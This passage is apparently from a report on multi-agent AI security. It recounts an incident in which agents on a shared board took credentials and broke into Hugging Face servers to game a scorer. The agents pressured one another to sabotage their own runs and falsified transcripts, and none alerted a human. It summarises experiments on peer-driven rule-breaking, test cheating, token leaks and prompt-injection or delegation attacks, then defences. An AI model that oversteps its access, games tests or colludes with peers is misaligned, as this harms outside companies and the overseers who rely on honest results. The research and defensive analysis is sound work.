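The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others information. One agent agreed and then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. A second agent told the first that it had already lost its chance of passing, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". The first agent wrote in its reasoning that "continuity and fairness" were grounds to go ahead, and it appears to have done so.

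The agents targeted Hugging Face because files stored there might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and a second agent reproduced the method and shared it. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

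Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, and nobody has explained why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The agents had not found a general way past the scorer by then. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

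| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Doing a job that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

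About 60 of the 100 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI has a different emphasis, saying that the agents looked to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had also written in July, before either report was out, that the agents were looking for answers. The accounts are largely compatible, since 89 of the agents showed at least some interest in solutions or records. But many of these agents had already decided that their task was impossible, so a solution would have seemed of little use to them. The researchers did not have time to check the model's classifications in detail.

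Only 21 of the 100 mentioned helping others, but an agent acting for its own benefit can still get its target and method from the group. These agents got the credentials, the way in and the false belief about the scorer from the board. Across the whole incident, Wijk and colleagues also found many cases of agents sharing discoveries from which they had nothing to gain. One noted that its task did not tell it to help anybody and that the board was risky, but also thought it might be unfair to keep its discovery to itself.

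Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports from its own work with groups of agents that they still struggle to treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals. This may partly explain how agents lead one another to break rules. If an agent hardly distinguishes another agent's request from its own task, it has little reason to ask whether it should accept the request.

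### What the agents wrote about each other

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few asked themselves whether it was ethical. One acknowledged that it was exceeding the intended scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another was asked to sacrifice its own run and concluded, "We should obey collective."

Some agents looked to others on the board to learn what was allowed. One had found credentials for a cloud service and considered itself free to see what they opened because nobody on the board had prohibited it. This deference could also restrain an agent. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent obeyed. Both agents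 kept working with a group that was breaking into a company.

Few agents held back on their own. Wijk and colleagues found one that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, and another that decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but otherwise carried on. They found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. Some of these thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some agents raised concerns with the board instead.

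Some of this was probably peer pressure, but nearly all the agents ran on the same model, had the same training and were stuck on the same kind of task, so many of them might have made the same decision alone. Participation rose suddenly, perhaps because agents were following others who joined, or perhaps because one agent had just posted a method that worked. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same agents without the board, or with a board on which the others behaved differently.

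It is also unclear how far the incident applies to agents that companies use every day. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software of Codex, its commercial coding product, and found that agents broke into infrastructure outside the task less than 1% as often. The result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells the product. If it holds, the missing safeguards contributed much more to the incident than the agents' ability to talk to each other.

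### Was it collusion?

The case for calling this collusion is that the agents cooperated even though OpenAI had tried to isolate them. Isolation mattered because an ExploitGym score means little unless each agent earns it alone. One agent described the board as a "covert mailbox". In the dataset of Wijk and colleagues, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% falsified small parts of them in tests, using methods that spread through the board.

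However, no agent received an instruction to conspire, and the agents do not seem to have agreed on any purpose beyond passing their tests. OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents, so they may have taken requests on the board for legitimate instructions. The agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer and get past automated security checks, but the researchers found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

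The investigators' vocabulary does not settle the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposed that investigators of such incidents examine whether different instances of a model had "colluded". The corresponding question in the final investigation was about "significant collaboration". Wijk and colleagues also write mostly of collaboration. They mention "colluding" when they discuss their own method, because they worried that GPT-5.6 Sol might side with the agents whose transcripts it was reading.

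The objections are mainly about motive and planning, but collusion requires neither malice nor an order. Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high, for example, have no instruction to do so. So it seems right to say that the agents colluded against the test. The word fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because Hugging Face had never relied on these agents to act separately. From Hugging Face's point of view, a large group of agents broke in, which is close to a swarm attack except that no operator had ordered it.

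### Teammates who change their minds

Check Point, a security company, ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of peers. Laurmaa, a Check Point engineer who worked on the test, describes it in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. An agent on a finance team had to complete a report that required a file in a folder its instructions told it not to open. The correct response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers had written all the updates in advance, so they could repeat a situation hundreds of times and change only what the teammates did.

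In some runs, the teammates argued for opening the folder. In others, they agreed to respect the rule but later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to do the same.

| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder | Baseline in the same series |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
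| Argued that a brief look would cost less than the delay | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One changed its mind | 48% | 33% |
| Four changed their minds | 74% | 44% |
| Eight changed their minds | 98% | 44% |

The agent became more careful when other agents argued for breaking the rule, but less careful when it saw examples of them breaking it. Laurmaa suggests that the agent recognises an argument as pressure, whereas a teammate that agrees with the rule and then changes its mind seems to have learned something new. An attack that spreads by example could also be hard to spot, because none of its messages contains a request.

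However, the agent may have inferred from evidence that the restriction had been lifted, rather than conforming to the group. The board contained an unverified message to that effect, which became more believable when eight teammates that had accepted the rule all stopped following it. Even so, the agent had no permission to open the folder. Repeating the test without the message would help separate the two explanations.

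The numbers also depend on how Check Point set up the test. It adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, because an undecided agent is the easiest to influence in either direction. The rise from 44% to 98% multiplied the odds of breaking the rule by about 62. If the same factor applied to an agent that broke the rule only 1% of the time, eight changes of mind would raise its rate to about 39%, and an agent that started at 0.1% would rise to about 6%. Nobody has shown that the factor stays the same for such agents, but the calculation gives an idea of how much of the 98% could be due to the starting point.

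The two baselines also differ by 11 percentage points, which Laurmaa attributes to randomness in the agent's behaviour. The effect of a single teammate was only slightly larger, at 15 points. The results for four and eight teammates differ from the baselines by far more. All the results come from one scenario and one model, which Laurmaa does not name. His article ends with a description of a product that Check Point sells to monitor agents and block unsafe actions.

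The most useful result may be that the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason in more than 400 violations that followed a change of mind. About 90% of the time it gave no explanation, and otherwise it cited the message about the lifted restriction. If the agents at OpenAI were similar, the share that mentioned helping others (21 in 100) would be a poor measure of how many the group had influenced.

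Laurmaa contrasts this with the line "peers doing it", which he describes as one of the messages that OpenAI published. Wijk and colleagues print the line as an agent's private reasoning. A message could have been meant to persuade others, whereas private reasoning shows the agent persuading itself. The line also shows that agents sometimes name their peers as a reason, at least in reasoning that an investigator can read.

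### A hundred agents that were told not to cheat

Laurmaa reports that messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones. In a larger experiment by Google DeepMind, the examples came from real agents from the start. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a hundred agents worked on mathematical proofs on a shared platform that published every proof it accepted. Some agents got fraudulent proofs accepted. Others found these while looking for good techniques, worked out the trick and saved it in their own reference files.

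Most of the agents (62%) never noticed the cheating. Another 24% reported it, 9% ignored the rules outright, and 5% refused to cheat at first but did so later. More agents therefore reported the cheating than cheated themselves (14% in total). If those that reported it count as refusers, about one in six refusers later cheated.

One of the agents that switched to cheating had seen others cheat without any consequence, and reasoned that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". In this case, its peers' behaviour did show that nobody was enforcing the rule. The design also put honest agents at a disadvantage. Each problem went permanently to whichever agent submitted a proof first, so an agent that kept to the rules could lose problems to agents that cheated. Another agent responded by deciding to cheat faster. The experiment doesn't show how many agents would have switched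 if others' cheating hadn't put them at a disadvantage.

Unlike the 24% that reported the cheating, none of the agents at OpenAI tried to alert a person. The two groups differed in too many ways to identify the cause. They had different tasks and training, and the proof-writing agents had been explicitly told not to cheat. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board had also been trying to cheat before they met the others, so there may have been few among them who were likely to report it.

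Angelo (2026) reports in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* that Emergence AI, a lab that develops AI for businesses, ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats, and that the agents could easily team up to get around safety restrictions. Eight simulations can show that this is possible, but they are too few to estimate how often it would happen.

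### A forum that asks for a secret

The peers in these experiments mostly set an example, but those at a hackathon run by AE Studio and sponsored by the non-profit AI Alignment Foundation made demands. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes a coding agent that had to repair a faulty pricing program. The agent held a secret access token that it had been explicitly told not to share with anyone. It could visit a forum where 24 other agents offered to help with the repair if it posted the token and ran an installation script.

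The researchers tested nine models in 181 trials and compared the results with those from an ordinary help forum.

| | Forum with 24 demanding agents | Ordinary forum |
|---|---|---|
| Posted the secret token | 15% | 2% |
| Ran the untrusted script | 24% | 0% |

The comparison shows that a hostile forum is more dangerous than a normal one, but not how much the number of agents contributed, because the two forums seem to have differed in both who was asking and what they asked for. A single agent making the same offer might have had nearly the same effect. Testing this would require keeping the demand the same and varying the size of the group, as Check Point did with its teammates.

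In other runs, the researchers told the agent that another agent would replace it if it failed. It then ran the script 34% of the time, compared with 19% without the threat. In another 49 runs, the researchers did not mention the forum. The agent still opened it in 80% of those runs and signed up in 59%, but it posted the token in only three runs and ran the script in only five. An agent looking for help can evidently find a harmful forum on its own, much as the agents at OpenAI found the message board.

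The averages hide large differences between models, so the 15% figure overstates the risk for some and understates it for others. Most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, which are published for anyone to run. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 consecutive trials, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Providers' filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a complete score.

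These results differ from Check Point's, where direct pressure reduced violations. This may be because the forum offered something the agent needed, while most of Check Point's teammates only argued. The closest parallel in Check Point's test is the favour, which also reduced violations, but the teammate had already given its help and could not withhold it. The choice of model may also explain the difference. Check Point has not said which model it used, but the two findings would be easy to reconcile if that model resists pressure as well as GPT-6.1-Sol did.

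AE Studio also examined whether the agents admitted breaking the rules. Of 43 agents that shared the token, eight said so without being asked, and all 43 admitted it when asked directly. Of 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered this and 109 admitted it when asked. These counts must include runs beyond the 181 trials, in which only about 27 agents would have posted the token and 43 run the script. The admissions suggest that agents that don't mention a violation are often not determined to hide it. An investigator who asks an agent what it did may well get a true answer. Asking why may be less productive, since Check Point's agent never named its teammates even when it did explain itself.

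## Does having several agents create new risks or only spread old ones?

Even if the wholesale company had given all its tools to one agent, that agent could still have mistaken the line planted in the doctored invoice for an instruction, exported the customer list and emailed it. A sceptic can therefore argue that most of what is called multi-agent risk is already familiar from single agents. A company that agrees would spend its money on better models and tighter permissions, and little on testing how its agents work together.

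### The case that little is new

The company lost its customer list because a model treated a stranger's text as an instruction and an agent could send customer records to anyone without approval. Neither fault requires a second agent, and Hardy's compiler misused its permissions long before language models existed. Most reported attacks on teams of agents have the same causes. For example, the false status report in control-flow hijacking is text that a model wrongly acts on. Forged messages, replayed messages and impostors are old problems in computer networks.

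*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) argues that teams of agents are open to the same attacks as single agents and also have new weaknesses, such as prompt infection, in which an attack spreads from one agent to another. A sceptic would call this prompt injection that comes from another agent.

Dividing work among agents can also protect a company. An attacker who fools the wholesaler's reader agent must still get a request past the orchestrator and the emailer, and either may refuse. A long list of multi-agent threats is weak evidence of new risks if a language model proposed them, as in the comparison of sixteen frameworks.

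The opposing argument is that teams can fail in ways a single agent cannot. The wholesaler relies on the reader to check the coder, and that check fails if the two stop acting independently. Teams also split up work, which can leave every agent with too little information to recognise the harm, whereas a single agent that reads the invoice and sends the email sees both. Experiments are needed to show whether this makes teams more dangerous in practice.

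### Four roles that interaction can play

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that the interaction between agents can play in a security failure. Each needs a different kind of evidence.

A failure is *inherited* if it stays much the same when the agents don't interact. Suppose a line in an invoice makes the agent reading it report the wrong total. A single agent doing the whole job would probably make the same mistake. Researchers could test this by giving the same invoices to the team and to a single agent with the same model, tools and permissions. If the two fail about equally often, the failure is inherited.

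The same test can reveal an *amplified* failure, which is possible with one agent but becomes more likely, spreads further, lasts longer or does more damage in a team. Suppose the company runs the reader on a cheap model. A forged notice of a supplier's new bank details might rarely fool the orchestrator if it read the notice itself, but often fool it through the reader's summary.

A *composition-induced* failure appears only when agents or steps combine. For example, one invoice might describe customer records as billing documents, and another might ask for copies of all billing documents. Neither does any harm alone, but after different agents had summarised them, the orchestrator could act on both and send out the customer records. Researchers would test each invoice separately and then both together. They should also give both to a single agent. If it sends the records too, the harm comes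 from combining the texts and does not depend on having several agents.

A *structurally multi-agent* failure compromises a relation between agents, such as the independence of the reader agent's check on the coder agent. One agent cannot collude with itself, so a single-agent comparison would be meaningless. Researchers have to keep both agents and the check, and vary how the agents are connected. Nakamura and colleagues did this in Colosseum by comparing teams with and without a private channel.

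Whether a team of agents seems to create a new risk depends on which single agent researchers compare it with. Suppose a team leaks a customer list by email. A reader agent working alone without a mail tool could never leak the list, so the team's leak would look like a new risk. But a single agent with every tool might leak it more often than the team. Comparing the team with the fully equipped agent is fairer if the company would otherwise have given one agent the whole job.

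### How rarely researchers make the comparison

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, at least one of the failures could also happen to a single agent, but only six tested a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works on a team but not whether having a team made any difference. Thirty-six works, including some of those 21, study failures that have no meaningful single-agent counterpart. Of these, 12 varied the relation between the agents, for example by removing communication links. The other 24 used a different control or had no clear comparison of this kind.

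One of the six is *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025), which found that widely used team designs introduce weak points. The audit's detailed table lists eight works with a single-agent comparison, so two of them presumably study failures outside the group of 21. On either count, most of this literature lacks the comparison needed to tell whether having several agents creates new risks or only spreads old ones.

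It also offers little evidence about teams whose members change. In 42 of the 44 works, the same agents took part from start to finish. The other two let agents create more agents, but only to a limited extent and under one administrator. None of the 44 therefore tests what happens when independently run agents join or leave a company's team, which open protocols such as Agent2Agent make possible.

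### Why attack success rates cannot be ranked

Comparing attack success rates across studies does not reliably fill the gap. Thirteen of the 44 works calculate such a rate, but Yang and colleagues found that they count different events. So if single agents fail 10% of the time in one paper and teams fail 60% of the time in another, teams are not necessarily more dangerous.

Suppose researchers send the wholesaler 100 doctored invoices. The reader agent repeats the planted request in 60 cases, the orchestrator adds it to the plan in 40, and the customer list leaves the company in 10. The attack's success rate is 60%, 40% or 10%, depending on which of these outcomes counts as success. Rates also depend on whether they are measured per agent or per job. If each of four agents independently has a 10% chance of breaking a rule during a job, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about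 34%.

Published definitions of a successful attack differ just as much. Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the correct social security numbers reached the attacker's address. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) measures the share of user tasks in which the system meets the attacker's goal, and uses a language model to decide whether it did. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the manipulation took place, the system completed its task and nothing blocked the run, even if the attack did no damage. In one of its scenarios, an agent misreported a stock price. The attack succeeded by this definition 44% of the time, but its average impact was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

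Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers state the unit and the event, for example as a rate per message or per run, and report each stage separately when an attack spreads. Until researchers do this, comparisons within a single study are the most useful because the definition stays the same.

### The same harmful requests, with one agent and with several

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They tested a single agent and 12 team designs on the same three existing sets of harmful requests, for using a browser (100 tasks), writing code (160) and controlling a desktop computer (44), and kept the scoring rules the same. The team designs differed in the agents' roles and tools, the topology, and what each agent could see of the others' work.

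The attacker was a user who simply asked for something harmful. The study therefore tests whether a team is easier to misuse and does not cover prompt injection or collusion. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task under seven of the designs.

| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
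| Orchestrator directing one executor step by step | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists, all in contact with each other | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The team did worse than the single agent in 27 of 36 comparisons across 12 team designs and three settings. The largest increases are far too big to be chance. The apparent improvements are less certain, since a drop from 10 to 5 harmful tasks out of 100 could easily be luck. The desktop results are also weak, because 4.5% of 44 tasks is only two. A language model scored the runs, and when the researchers checked a tenth of the unreviewed logs, they disagreed with 7% of its scores. They corrected the errors they found, but similar ones probably remain in the rest.

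No design was safest in every setting. An orchestrator with specialists was the riskiest design in the browser, while a chain was the riskiest for code. Hagag and colleagues think this is because the designs differ in how much of the request each agent sees. In the browser, the single agent refused 75% of the harmful requests at the planning stage, but the teams with specialists refused only 40% to 45%. Each specialist received a small instruction, such as clicking a button, that looked harmless out of context. In the coding chain, a design agent turned the request into what looked like an ordinary specification, and refusals at the planning stage fell from 84% to 8%.

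One of their own results doesn't fit well with the explanation that agents comply because they lack context. When every agent could see the full history of the others' actions and reasoning, the four-specialist browser team completed 33% of the harmful tasks, compared with 31% before. More visibility consistently improved safety in only one of the six combinations of task and topology that the researchers tested.

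The choice of model made at least as much difference as the design. Splitting the browser work between two specialists raised the rate from 9% to 40% with Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% with Llama 70B. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% in the browser, however the roles were divided, and it completed none of the harmful coding tasks under any design. This supports the sceptic's view that better models will solve much of the problem, but in desktop control even strong models became more vulnerable with simple delegation.

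Hagag and colleagues also warn that ordinary performance tests don't reveal the danger, because browser teams with specialists did slightly better than the single agent on harmless tasks. The difference was only one or two of 42 tasks, and in coding the same kind of team did worse on the harmless tasks too. The warning still holds for the browser, where a team with nearly the same capability as the single agent was up to 3.8 times as likely to complete a harmful task.

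### A strong orchestrator with a weak reader

The teams in that study mostly ran on one model, but commercial products often give routine reading to a cheaper one. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested two coding products that can delegate work to sub-agents, Claude Code and Codex. They asked questions about 180 invented facts and planted forged records in the files, always alongside the genuine record. Each forgery had two visible flaws, an implausible date and a missing reference number. In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 the reader. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol was the orchestrator and GPT-5.6 Terra the reader.

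| Forged answers accepted, out of 180 | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model with weak reader | Strong model with equally strong reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, forged expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, forged expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

These results support both answers. The team does much worse than the strong model alone, so the failure is amplified. But it does slightly or even considerably better than the weak model alone, so the fault seems to come from using the weak model as the reader. Delegation to an equally strong reader did almost no harm. The paper's subtitle calls this a break that appears only in multi-agent systems, but the weak model made the same kind of mistake on its own. Companies still face a practical danger, because they may have tested the strong model and assumed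 that the whole system was equally safe.

The orchestrator's reports suggest that provenance details lost in the summaries contributed to the failures. When Opus 5 read the five forged documents itself, it noticed the missing reference number every time. Haiku 4.5's summaries mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases. The orchestrator accepted the forgery in 21 of those 96 cases (22%), and in 54 of the 84 cases where the summary didn't mention it (64%). With the forged expert note, however, the omission made no clear difference, so lost provenance cannot be the whole explanation.

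These are also the cases the strong model handled well alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, accepted another kind of forgery, a false correction notice, 172 times out of 180, so a weak reader could hardly make the result worse. Wang and Mannby designed the forgeries so that only a careful reader would catch them, and they required the orchestrators to delegate, though an orchestrator given the choice might have opened the file itself.

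### A failure that one agent cannot have

The best controlled example of a failure that needs more than one agent is a loop. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compared one web agent with a team that had the same model, tools, browser and task. In the paper's "Telephone Loop" attack, a malicious website directed a shopping agent to get verification from a research agent, and a second website directed the research agent to hand the matter back. The two agents waited for each other until the run crashed. At baseline, the attack succeeded in an average of 80% of runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it.

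The zero result for single agents follows from the experiment's design, because the attack needs a second agent to hand the task to. The experiment therefore shows that such a failure can occur and how often the attack works on these models. The crash also came from the way CrewAI, the framework used in the experiment, tracks unfinished delegations, and another framework might handle the loop better. The job failed, but the only data stolen was the name of an agent's role.

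Malla and Siby also tried two attacks that can work on a single agent: a fake login page, and a false repair tip that led the system to upload its session data. For each attack, the team of agents did much worse than the single agent in at least one combination of model and setting. Overall, resistance depended mostly on the model.

### How far a fault travels inside a team

Rahman and colleagues ask how much damage spreads beyond the agents that an attacker controls. They built a finance system with seven specialist agents running on GPT-4o-mini, and ran each request twice from the same database state, once normally and once with an attack. For each agent, they measured how far its output moved away from the normal run, and then calculated

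harm amplification = change across all the agents ÷ change in the attacked agents

A value of 1 means that the damage stayed where it started. The results below are for the system without defences.

| What the researchers altered | Attack success rate | Harm amplification | Average impact (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58% | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| Several agents with matching errors | 69% | 1.47 | 0.30 |
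| Information that the agents share | 71% | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| Errors that start later or persist | 60% | 1.49 | 0.49 |

The ratio falls automatically when more agents are under attack from the start. If six agents take part and all change equally, the ratio is 6 with one attacked agent and 2 with three, although the total change is the same. Rahman and colleagues call the case with several compromised agents collusion. Its average impact was higher than that of a single compromised agent, so its lower ratio of 1.47 does not mean that it is less harmful. The researchers wrote the agents' matching errors, so the agents did not choose to cooperate.

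The measure also counts changes in wording, some of which may be ordinary variation between runs. The impact depended on where the fault occurred. When the researchers changed one agent's risk rating, the average impact was 0.31, six times that of the false stock price, because later agents relied on the rating to decide whether a request was safe.

HARP shows that a fault can spread through a team of agents. It has no single-agent version of the finance system, so it doesn't show that the team is more dangerous than one agent, which might also act on a false risk rating.

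### Which parts are new

On this evidence, orchestration abuse mostly starts with old faults. An attacker gets in through prompt injection, excessive permissions or a careless model, and the sceptic is right that a company should deal with these first. Handovers between agents can then amplify the failures in new ways. Splitting a harmful request among agents can weaken a model's refusals, and a weak model that reads material for a strong orchestrator can remove the signs that would have warned it. The size of these effects depends heavily on the models. Delegation loops are new in a stronger sense, but the direct evidence for them comes from one framework, where they caused only crashes.

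The same splitting helps attackers who run their own agents, at least with older models. GPT-5.4's near-zero rates in the browser and in coding suggest that some newer models are harder to use this way.

Collusion is by definition distinct from single-agent risks, because it destroys the independence between separate agents. That is a reason to test for it separately, but not evidence of how common it is. Experiments that vary the relation between agents can help distinguish collusion from errors that agents share because they run on the same model. So far, these experiments give little evidence that a company's own agents would collude unprompted.

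## What protects the orchestration layer?

The doctored invoice went through four handovers before the customer list left the wholesale company. Prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so most defences are designed to limit the damage when an agent mistakes untrusted text for an instruction.

Yang and colleagues compare defences by asking which attack path each should break, what it can observe, when it can intervene, what it must trust, and what would need repair if it fails. The table applies some of these questions to the invoice.

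| Control | Where it could stop the invoice attack | What it must see | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Nowhere, because every agent was genuine | Who sent each message | The register of agents and the signing keys |
| Permissions that shrink at each delegation | The coder's export of customer records | Every delegation and tool call | The service that issues permissions |
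| Limits on the next call | The orchestrator's request for an export | The order and purpose of calls | The plan made beforehand |
| Fixed message fields and information-flow rules | The reader's summary, or the outgoing email | Every message and tool call | The monitor and the people who write the rules |
| Separate memory and tools | Later jobs that would read the planted request | Reads and writes to memory | The labels that show where entries came from |
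| Restricted topology | The orchestrator, if it has a filter | Which agents can reach each other | The message router |
| Human approval | The outgoing email | The recipient, the data and the employee's original request | The reviewer's attention |

### Verified identity

Companies already have standard ways to check which program is acting and for whom. With OAuth, the most common, a user can give an application access to an account without sharing a password. The application receives a token that permits certain actions. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a company has to authenticate both the agent's software and the person who delegated authority to it.

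Checks between agents can be weak. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, points out that an agent declares its own identity in its Agent2Agent card, and nothing confirms it. An orchestrator that chooses agents by their cards can therefore choose an impostor.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend giving every running agent its own lasting identity, so that anyone reading the logs can tell two copies of the same agent apart. Each identity should be traceable to a named person who is accountable for it, and agents should not borrow an employee's login or share an account. Many companies seem far from doing this. In a survey of 285 IT and security professionals cited in *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), only 23% had a formal strategy for agent identity.

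BlockA2A, described in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), goes further by anchoring audit logs in a blockchain, which helps companies hold each other's agents accountable. But verifying the sender and keeping a tamper-proof log would not have stopped the customer list from leaving the company. Verifying identity is useful mainly because permissions and investigations depend on it.

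### Permissions that shrink at each delegation

Reid and colleagues write that mature standards can already link an agent to an accountable owner. Tracing the agent's authority through a chain of agents is harder. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that OAuth was not designed to efficiently handle agents that delegate to other agents. *AIP* adds that OAuth tokens contain no record of the chain, and that an agent cannot narrow a token's scope before passing it on.

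Several proposals put the missing information into the token. The credential in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) identifies the agent and the user, and lists what the agent may do and in which context. *HDP* (2026) adds a signed entry for every agent in the chain, so any recipient can trace a request back to the person who authorised it. Goswami's Agentic JWT, a draft internet standard, ties the permission to the user's intent and workflow, according to Yang and colleagues.

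Patil's SentinelAgent is a prototype with published tests. A central program, which is not a language model, issues all tokens. When the employee asks for a check of this month's invoices, it issues a first token that lists the permitted actions. An agent that wants to delegate part of the job has to request another token, and the central program refuses unless

permissions in the new token ⊆ permissions in the old token

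where ⊆ means "contained in". Each token also includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which lets an investigator follow any action back to the employee. While the agents work, a second component blocks any tool call that the token does not list, and a third checks what kind of data comes out.

At the wholesaler, the coder's token might allow it to query only the order records. If the coder then tried to export the customer list for the supplier, the attempt would fail. If the job required customer records, the output check might still keep them out of a letter about an invoice.

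This works only if the first token grants narrow access, and Patil bases that token on the user's role. In the earlier experiment with the personnel database, the user was allowed to see the private table, so a role-based token could have left that table accessible. A company would do better to base the token on the task, although someone would then have to work out what access each kind of task requires.

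SentinelAgent also uses a small language model to check whether a delegated task still serves the original request. The wording of the task often isn't enough to tell. One of Patil's examples is a request to compile outreach data on veterans for partner organisations, which could mean community support or selling the data to insurers. The check caught only 3 of 23 carefully paraphrased attacks. An attacker might also exploit a rule that overrides the model when it flags a request containing a harmless word such as "verify" and no forbidden words.

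The main test had 516 invented scenarios from government work, including 150 attacks. The limit on tool calls stopped 86.7% of the attacks. Together with the output check, it stopped all 150 and blocked none of the 366 harmless requests. The intent check was not needed for this result.

This perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears because Patil designed both the attacks and the defence. Most of the attacks consist of a call that is not on the permitted list or an output with an unpermitted label, which are what the system checks for. The simulated outputs were already labelled, whereas a real system would have to recognise, for example, a customer list in an attachment. Patil also claims full coverage of nine of OWASP's ten agentic risks, but six of the ten names in Patil's mapping don't match the list that Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced. For example, ASI07 appears as unsafe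 code generation instead of insecure communication between agents.

The checks added about 20 milliseconds per step. The test results are consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 1%. If the wholesaler processed 300 invoices a month with four delegated steps each, checks with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly block 12 steps a month. The greater risk is probably the central program, because anyone who takes it over can issue any permission.

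### Limits on the next call

False status reports can hijack an orchestrator because it reads text from outside before deciding which agent to call next. A company can decide in advance which calls may follow which. For the invoice check, the reader could pass totals to the coder, and the coder could pass discrepancies to the emailer, but no summary could trigger an export of customer records. Yang and colleagues cite research on control-flow hijacking that restricts later calls this way while the system runs.

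Reid and colleagues recommend a stricter method called plan-as-code. A planning agent writes a short program without processing the data itself. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks transfers to unauthorised destinations. If the planner never reads the invoice, the planted line can't change the plan, but it might still change a value the program uses, such as the total that the coder compares with the order records.

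Fixing the order in which agents act did not protect AutoGen's round-robin teams from hijacking, so limits also have to cover what each agent may do on its turn.

Strict limits make a team of agents less flexible. If the agent that reads files cannot open one, an orchestrator that is free to choose can try another agent, but one with a fixed plan may have to stop and ask. This may be a small loss for routine work such as checking invoices. Reid and colleagues suggest first asking whether a job needs autonomous agents at all, since an ordinary program that calls a language model at set points may be enough.

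### Message fields and information-flow rules

The planted line reached the orchestrator because the reader could write its summary as free text. Reid and colleagues recommend "structured handoffs", in which agents pass messages by filling in specified fields. If the reader could report only the supplier, invoice number and total, it would have nowhere to put a request for customer data.

Fields also make omissions visible. In an example by Reid and colleagues, an assistant asks another agent to book a trip but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent guesses the wrong city when the request is free text, but stops and asks when it sees an empty field. A required field might also have helped in the experiment where a weak reader often failed to tell a strong orchestrator about a missing reference number. But a field for general comments would bring back most of the original problem.

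*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed fields with rules about where data may go. Before an agent sends a message or uses a tool, a monitor checks that the action's fields have the right form and compares the action with the company's rules. It can then allow the action, block it, or remove the forbidden part. One rule hides patients' phone numbers from a supervisor. Another allows messages to patients only if an agent has queried the patient database within the past hour.

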